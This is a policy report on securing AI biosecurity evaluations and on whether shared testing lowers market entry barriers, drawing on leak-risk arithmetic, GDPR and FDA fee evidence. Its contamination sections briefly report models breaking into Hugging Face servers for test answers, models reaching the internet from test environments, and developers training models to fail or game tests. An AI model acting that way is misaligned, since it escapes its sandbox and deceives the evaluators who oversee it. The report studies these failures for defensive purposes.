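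Some of this material is an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spreads. An attention hazard is milder because it points people towards a dangerous idea without giving instructions. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) faced both with *ABC-Bench*, which gives AI agents three laboratory-related tasks, including getting round DNA suppliers' order screening. They withheld the prompt for that task but published a description and the scores. They accept that this draws attention to the subject, but think the benefit outweighs the risk because major AI companies already use the tests before releasing models.

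### What needs protection

| What the provider holds | Who could misuse it | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers | Someone planning an attack, or a developer that wants a better score | A guide to which knowledge matters, and scores that mean nothing |
| Findings about weaknesses | Anyone trying to get past a model's safeguards | Misuse before the developer repairs the model |
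| Models without safeguards | Thieves, including foreign states, and dishonest insiders | Dangerous help with no refusals or monitoring |
| Developers' trade secrets | Rival developers | Lost business, and fewer applications for testing |

The danger from a stolen model depends on whether its developer releases the weights. Once the weights are public, the theft of a version with its refusals removed adds little danger, because anyone can make one. But if a start-up offers its model only as a hosted service, such a theft would permanently undo the protection from its classifier and account checks.

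More people may see a model than its developer expects. According to NIST, evaluators from across the US government may take part in tests by the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

### When a model has already seen the questions

Test contamination happens when a model has been exposed to the questions or answers before the test. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, after finding that leading models from several companies had been trained on its solutions. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC published the news in *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed*.

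A model with web search can also find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels: search results that only identify the benchmark, pages that reveal some of a question's context, and pages that contain both question and answer. In an extreme case reported by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

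Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of biology knowledge, which might put a start-up through an unnecessary round of expert testing, but it can make a model look safer on a test of refusals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose deployment standard is that a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. A model trained to refuse those exact queries could pass and still answer reworded ones. A dishonest developer could also train its model to fail a knowledge test.

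### How the chance of a leak grows

Suppose each recipient of a test has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. With *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The chance of a leak in a year is about 5% with five recipients, 40% with fifty and 87% with two hundred. The risk grows with time in the same way, so five recipients who keep the test for ten years also have about a 40% chance of leaking it.

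The calculation assumes that leaks are independent, meaning that a leak by one recipient doesn't change the chance of a leak by another. In practice, leaks often share a cause. If all fifty recipients stored the test with one cloud company, and a break-in there were the only risk, the chance of a leak would stay at 1%, but a break-in would expose all fifty copies at once.

Information leaked from one company can also help people gain access to another company's models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that a few people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, on the day the company announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). The group guessed the model's location, partly from information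 that hackers had taken from another company, Mercor.

Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies, but a security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. A provider should therefore count the people with access as well as the firms. If the 1% chance of a leak applied to each person, the chance of at least one leak across fifty firms with four readers each would be 87%.

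Vetting lowers each recipient's yearly chance of a leak. If it cut that chance from 1% to 0.2%, the chance of at least one leak among fifty recipients would fall from 40% to about 10%. Hosted testing, in which the provider runs the test itself, reduces the number of recipients. Even if the provider were more likely to be targeted and had a 3% yearly chance of a leak, that figure wouldn't rise with the number of developers it served, as long as none of them could see the questions.

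The acceptable chance of a leak depends on how much harm the leak would do. The Virology Capabilities Test cost about $400,000 to build. If a provider had to replace a similar test after a leak, the expected cost with fifty recipients would be about $158,000 a year, or $3,200 per recipient, compared with $3,900 per recipient if there were only five. If spoiled scores were the only harm, wide sharing would be worth the risk, as long as the provider noticed the leak. But new questions can't undo the release of hazardous information, so the provider should assess how dangerous a test is before deciding how many people may have it.

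### Five ways to share without handing everything over

Running the test on the provider's machines protects the questions best, but the provider then has to hold the developer's weights. The Commerce Department centre's agreements with large developers allow for tests in classified environments, for example. If the model stays on the developer's servers instead, every question passes through them and may end up in the logs. An open-weight laboratory avoids this choice after release, because the provider can download the model like anyone else.

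A fault at a shared provider can also affect many tests. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic found four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. OpenAI describes a similar failure at Irregular, one of its testing partners, where a misconfigured test environment let models go online. A biology agent that got online could look up answers or expose the questions.

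A provider can also publish scores but keep the questions private, as SecureBio does with its public tracker for BioTIER. Developers can see how their models rank, but not which answers to fix. Attackers can also see which models refuse least. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* advises against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models, but allows evaluators to name vulnerable models that are already public. That seems reasonable, since an attacker could find a permissive public model by trying a few.

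Harmless stand-in tasks need the least security. In one ABC-Bench task, an agent writes code that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. Liu and colleagues tried the task on a real robot with a commercial kit, and an OpenAI model succeeded in all three experiments. Other laboratories could safely repeat the work.

But performance on harmless tasks can be a poor guide to performance on dangerous ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% and 94% on a routine DNA-design task, but 39% and 78% on the task about order screening. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam came eighth of 13 models on routine molecular biology questions, with 48.5%, but first on questions about human pathogens.

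A provider can publish part of a test and keep the rest private. If a model does much better on the public part than on equally difficult private questions, it has probably trained on the public ones. With 100 questions in each part, a gap of more than about 14 percentage points would be hard to explain by chance. BioSecBench-Refusal released two of its 107 tasks. Those two show readers what the test is like but are far too few for this comparison. Publishing 50 would make the comparison possible, but might reveal too much about how to disguise a hazard.

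With vetted access, people get the material itself after a check. *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and SecureBio, is an application form for biology papers that researchers use to test whether a model can unlearn hazardous knowledge. Applicants name their institutions and collaborators and promise not to pass the papers on. They can enter "N/A" if they have no institution, and the form tells them to email if the papers don't arrive within 24 hours, which leaves little time for checks. O'Brien and colleagues used a WMDP collection to attack their own filtered models, so the material could also help a real attacker.

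*BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical safety, has stricter access terms. Applicants should state their purpose, institution and plan for handling the data, and may get only the smallest part they need. SecureBio also plans extra vetting for anyone, including biosecurity researchers, who requests BioTIER's most dangerous prompts. Stricter checks take more staff time, and a new company with no university affiliation may find them harder to pass.

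### When nobody outside can check the test

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench problems and found that nearly 60% had faulty tests, according to MEXC. A private biology test with as many faults could mislead developers for years. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that models can solve some tests based on DNA or protein sequences from simple clues such as sequence length. An outside scientist would need to see the sequences to notice this flaw.

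Secrecy also weakens accountability, because a company or agency could choose a flattering test without anyone knowing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests as a warning. It recommends that developers leave hazardous details out of public reports, share those details with an independent third party such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement. The public report can still include the number of questions, the grading method, a safe example and the results that would have changed the conclusion.

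A public provider can't independently check its own tests, and the Commerce Department's centre may be a poor choice for this while the administration restricts what the centre publishes. The provider could instead pay three outside biologists to spend five days each per year examining each secret test. At the $1,200 a day used earlier, that would cost $18,000 a year per test. The biologists should be free to publish their conclusions, even if they find that the test is bad.

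*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which could eventually let a developer prove that a particular private model got a stated score without revealing the model's weights or training data. This would stop a developer from inventing a score or secretly testing a different model, but someone would still have to read the questions to judge whether the score was meaningful.

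### The burden on small firms

Australia's rules for information about dangerous biological agents show what strict security involves. The Australian CDC (2026) says holders should not reuse drives that have stored sensitive information, because wiping doesn't remove everything. It also advises against keeping information about the most tightly controlled agents on networked computers.

A ten-person firm could buy a separate computer and destroy its old drives, but running a test on that computer would be much harder. Beam, for example, has 501 billion parameters, far too many for a desktop computer, so its developer would have to move the test questions to a larger system. Someone would also have to keep access records, train new staff and remove access when people left, which takes about as much work for ten test runs as for a thousand.

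There is little direct evidence on how security rules affect small AI developers. The nearest comparison is *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a dataset of survey responses from 520 biosafety professionals on rules for high-risk laboratory research in the United States. Financial support and difficulties with implementation varied significantly by type of organisation, and the researchers called for tailored rules and a fairer distribution of resources. Hosted AI testing would help a small firm more than a grant for security equipment, because the firm would never have to store the test questions.

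### What to publish, restrict or withhold

The Frontier Model Forum sorts information from biological tests into three groups: public, shared within trusted networks, and private. A provider could adapt this into a rule that it applies to each item separately, so that one dangerous detail doesn't keep a whole report secret:

1. Withhold anything that would directly help someone cause serious harm or get past a safeguard still in use. Show it only to people who must repair the problem or check the test. Protect trade secrets in the same way.
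2. Restrict anything less dangerous that would lose its value if developers trained on it, or that would help attackers if combined with other material. Run it for developers, or share it with vetted recipients.
3. Publish everything else, including the test's purpose, general method, number of questions, overall scores and limitations, and the names of the outside checkers.

If the provider's biologists disagree about an item, they should choose the more cautious option and set a date to reconsider. Some experts the Forum consulted want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. That makes sense, because the public may rely on such a claim and the evidence for it is usually less hazardous.

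The Forum also suggests that evaluators could share details of a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. This works for hosted models, but not for downloaded copies of open-weight models. For those, the provider should withhold the details for as long as they would give an attacker something unavailable from easier methods or other models.

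## Judging whether shared provision lowers barriers to entry

A provider that keeps its tests secure and independent is expensive to run, and its funders will eventually ask whether it has brought new developers into the market. Nobody can answer that yet, because no published study appears to have measured how biosecurity duties, or free tests and safeguards, affect the number of AI developers.

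The first two of the four steps in the entry-barrier argument, which concern fixed costs, look sound for testing and investigators. The other two, that these costs keep some firms out and that incumbents gain as a result, are untested. Researchers have had little to study because the American state laws exempt almost every small developer.

Economic theory shows only that safety rules can exclude firms from a market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which overly strict rules can drive a language model's supplier out of the market or lead its business customers to stop using the language model, while subsidies make safety investment cheaper. Legislators can't use the economic model to determine how strict a rule would have to be to exclude a real start-up, so the best available evidence comes from other industries.

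### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how firms use personal data, in May 2018. The most worrying result comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million Android apps from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the market, and that the entry of new apps fell by half. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, so the losses included apps that people would have used.

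One person can write an app in a few weeks, and even a modest legal cost may exceed what they hope to earn from it. A professor who builds a protein model or someone who cheaply fine-tunes a chatbot is in a similar position, unlike a laboratory that has already spent $30 million on training.

Customers' choices can also increase concentration among suppliers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked which suppliers more than 27,000 websites used during 2018 for services such as advertising and visitor counts. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, sites had cut their ties with suppliers by 15%, and concentration among suppliers had risen by 17%, because sites were more likely to keep the biggest ones. Google and Facebook gained the most. By the end of the year both changes had disappeared overall, though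 advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before.

A drug company might behave like those websites, keeping a large AI supplier and dropping a start-up whose safety it can't judge. In that case, a credible public test result could help the start-up more than a grant would. But Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group. Regulators also hardly enforced the law in 2018, so the rebound might not have happened under stricter enforcement. Sites' adoption of privacy tools explained less than 2% of the rebound, which weakly suggests that a shared tool wouldn't restore competition by itself.

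Another effect of the GDPR grew over time. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites, whose weekly visits were down 4.9% after three months and 10% after eighteen. The smallest sites were among those hit hardest, although nearly a quarter of the sites eventually gained visits. This doesn't contradict the rebound, which was in supplier ties rather than visits. But effects can grow over time, so evaluators shouldn't judge a biosecurity programme's effect on entry from its first few months.

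Brookings, a Washington think tank, accepts that the GDPR probably hurt innovation but argues that uncertainty about rules is the bigger obstacle. If the same is true of AI, clear guidance might lower barriers to entry more per dollar than free testing would.

### Fee waivers for small drug companies

Drug regulation offers some evidence on whether financial help attracts small firms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges companies to review new drugs. Its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4,682,003 for an application with clinical data in fiscal 2026. A company with fewer than 500 employees and no drug on the market can have the fee waived for its first application, but it must pay for later ones.

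The waiver has become much more valuable, but its use has barely grown. FDA's *FY 2016 PDUFA Financial Report* lists an average of 17 small-business waivers a year from fiscal 2007 to 2016. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* gives an average of 18 from 2019 to 2025, with 24 in 2023 and 10 in 2025. The fee rose from $896,200 in 2007 to $4.3 million in 2025, almost a fivefold increase before adjusting for inflation.

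The most likely explanation is that the fee is a small part of the cost of developing a new drug. ASPE's *FDA User Fees* (2023), a brief from the US health department's policy office, puts it at about 1%. Waiving the fee won't save a firm that can't pay for clinical trials. It's also impossible to tell from the figures how many firms would have given up without the waiver, because it was available throughout.

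Makers of generic drugs had no such waiver when the FDA began charging them fees in 2012. The ten largest companies held nearly half of all approvals but paid only about 14% of the fees on factories, according to *Economic Impacts of the Generic Drug User Fee Act Fee Structure* (2017). *The Generic Drug User Fee Amendments* (Berndt, Conti and Murphy, 2018) found that the number of manufacturing facilities fell by 10% to 11% between 2013 and 2017. The entry-barrier argument predicts this decline, but there was no comparison group, so the fees may not have caused it. Congress later revised the fee structure, partly in response to such concerns.

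A fee waiver exempts a drug company from the regulator's fee, but the company still has to pay for the trials. A shared AI testing service would do some of the expensive work, so it could have a larger effect on entry than a fee waiver does. The size of that effect depends on an AI developer's other costs.

### Biosecurity beside the other costs of entry

Biosecurity is a minor expense for a company training a model near the frontier. Reflection used more than 10,000 chips for one stage of Beam's training. Renting 10,000 chips at $4 per chip-hour costs $960,000 a day, so a $2 million testing programme costs about as much as two days of computing. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) attributes concentration in the industry mainly to the rising fixed cost of training, scarce high-quality data and competition for talent.

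The assessment changes when training is cheap. The first two rows of this table use prices and examples from earlier sections, and the third uses an invented training budget.

| Developer | Training compute | Biosecurity work | Biosecurity as a share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory using 10,000 chips for 30 days | $28.8 million | $2 million testing programme | 7% |
| Laboratory training a 6.9-billion-parameter model | $75,000 | $54,000 of specialists' time | 72% |
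| Firm fine-tuning another company's model | $1,000 | $30 to $1,500 of benchmark runs | 3% to 150% |

For a company with ten employees paid $250,000 each, the $54,000 in the middle row is only about 2% of the $2.5 million annual payroll. A university team has a much smaller payroll, so the same cost could use up a large part of its grant.

### What the open-weight gap shows about entry

The best closed models are not pulling far ahead of everything else, as we would expect if entry at the front of the market were closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared each leading open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a general index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

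The gap has not widened steadily either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release this year. Some laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and a general index is a weak measure of dangerous biological capabilities.

Many businesses build on these models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, found that American companies from start-ups to the Fortune 500 are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026),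 in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that the model-hosting company Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

Entry is therefore easiest for firms that adapt someone else's model. Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, found that applications to start a business in the United States grew more after 2022 in industries more exposed to AI, though other trends in those industries might explain the difference. A company as rich as Amazon can still train a competitive model from scratch. Entry is hardest for a small team that wants to train its own general-purpose model and earn a living from it.

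Releasing open weights gets such a team's model to users but does not secure revenue. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, those developers can survive this partly because they receive state funding and subsidised computing. The committee also accuses major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy capabilities from American models. A start-up without state funding or subsidised computing could have thousands of users and still go bankrupt, however much free biosecurity testing it received.

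A programme whose main aim is to lower entry barriers should therefore concentrate on university teams, firms that fine-tune models and laboratories that train small ones. There may be good safety reasons to test the models of a laboratory like Reflection, but free testing is unlikely to determine whether such a laboratory exists.

### Three cases for the two invented firms

In the earlier cost comparison, testing and safeguards cost the small firm $3.4 million, or 17% of its $20 million budget. They cost the large firm 2.2% of its $5 billion budget.

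Suppose first that a public provider covers most of the small firm's fixed costs. The provider does nine-tenths of the testing, and its shared night and weekend team replaces three of the firm's five investigators. The firm still pays $200,000 for testing, $400,000 for investigators and $400,000 to run classifiers. Its total falls to $1 million, or 5% of its budget, which is still more than twice the large firm's share.

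Now suppose the same support has a six-month queue, and the firm must complete the tests before releasing its model. If each month of delay costs it $500,000 in sales, the wait costs $3 million, more than the $2.4 million the support saves. With any wait longer than about five months, the firm would be better off paying for everything itself, provided it could find a tester straight away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors.

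Queues like this are quite likely. *Money for Nothin'*, a note by the law firm AGG, reports that in 2017 the FDA took three to five months just to decide on a small-business waiver. According to ASPE, the FDA also planned for about 2,350 requests a year for advice before medical-device applications but received up to 1,000 more. Waiting is especially harmful to open-weight laboratories. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out, and a six-month wait would have put it about eight months behind.

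In the third case, testing is optional at first. The small firm runs $20,000 of benchmarks, spends $400,000 on classifiers and has no investigators, for a total of $420,000, or 2.1% of its budget. Then a legislature notices that testing is now free and makes the full programme compulsory, or large customers start to demand it. Even with all the support from the first case, the small firm's costs rise to $1 million. The large firm already ran the full programme, so it pays nothing extra.

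| Case | Small firm before | Small firm after | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support arrives promptly | 17% | 5% | 2.2% |
| Support has a six-month queue | 17% | 20%, including lost sales | 2.2% |
| Support makes testing compulsory | 2.1% | 5% | 2.2% |

The provider in the third case could truthfully report that it saves the firm $2.4 million a year compared with doing the required work alone, but it would also have helped raise the barrier to entry. If the provider's funding ended, as MS-ISAC's federal money did, and the rule stayed in force, the firm's costs would jump to 17%.

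The extra testing might still be worthwhile, because it could find a dangerous model. But legislators should count the full cost to the firm, including work the provider doesn't cover. They could also suspend the requirement for small developers whenever the free service can't offer them an appointment within, say, 30 days. That exception would be too risky for an open-weight model with worrying benchmark scores, which should be tested first anyway.

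### Objections to helping new developers

Free support might subsidise careless companies. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) contrasts OpenAI, which delayed an open-weight model in 2025 for more safety testing, with DeepSeek and Alibaba, which soon released similar models without presenting comparable evaluations. But a developer that never intended to pay for testing saves no money when testing becomes free. The greater danger is that it takes the test, ignores the findings and advertises that an expert body examined its model. The provider can discourage this by publishing whether the developer fixed the problems the testers found, and by refusing further help if it didn't.

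Successful support would also create more developers to watch. Suppose support halves each developer's yearly chance of contributing to a serious incident, from 0.2% to 0.1%, but the number of developers grows from 10 to 30. The expected number of incidents per year then rises by half. How much this matters depends on what the newcomers build, since one model that beats existing open-weight models at biology could add more risk than many weaker ones. Support for the developer of such a model should come with conditions, such as testing before release.

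Incumbents might also get most of the benefit, because they have the staff to use every free tool. In the example above, a large firm that used the free testing would save the same $1.8 million as the small firm, which is 0.04% of the large firm's budget and 9% of the small firm's. The subsidy would do little to strengthen the large firm's position, but it would waste public money and lengthen the queue for testing. The provider could charge large firms the full cost. It could identify them by their investment in AI research and development, which determined coverage under the original FRONTIER Act, according to Ripon Advance.

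Finally, some small firms won't want the help, because weaker safeguards are part of what they sell. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how two researchers asked several models a question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All four open-weight models answered, and an expert rated the best two of their answers above one from an earlier Claude model. This was a single question, but a company that serves biologists frustrated by such refusals has an obvious reason to avoid a classifier that would make its own product refuse.

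Making the classifier free doesn't remove that objection. The provider would have to show that the classifier rarely blocks specialist research, or offer a safeguard that drives away fewer customers, such as shared identity checks. If a firm with a dangerous model still refuses, only a legal requirement or customer pressure is likely to change its mind.

### What a programme should record

A provider can collect most of the useful evidence from its own applicants, as long as it starts before the support does.

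| Measure | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users by size | Staff, budget and type of developer, for applicants and for those served | Many users may have needed no help |
| Waiting time | Days from application to usable result, including the slowest tenth | An average can hide long waits for small firms |
| Cost saved | The developer's total biosecurity spending before and after | The market price of the service exaggerates savings if the firm wouldn't have bought it |
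| Safeguards deployed | Which safeguards still work in the product three months later | Downloads don't show that anyone switched a classifier on |
| Releases delayed or abandoned | Planned and actual dates, with the reason for any change | Stopping a dangerous release is a success |

Reports of release delays need careful interpretation. ACT, a technology trade group, surveyed developers in the EU and the UK, and nearly 60% reported launch delays. ACT's members have an interest in lighter regulation, and people may blame a rule for a delay that had several causes. A provider will get better evidence if it asks for the planned release date on the application form and then asks about each change as it happens.

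These records still leave out developers who never apply, including people who gave up on starting a company. They also can't show what applicants would have done without help. If the service has more applicants than places, it could choose among similar, low-risk applicants by lottery and, a year later, compare those who got a place with those who didn't. It should test the riskiest models first, outside the lottery.

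Suppose 200 developers enter, 100 win places, and half of the losers release a model within the year. Comparing the two groups would have about an 84% chance of detecting a rise to 70% among the winners, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. With a few hundred developers to study, a programme could have a worthwhile effect on entry that evaluators would be unable to prove for several years.
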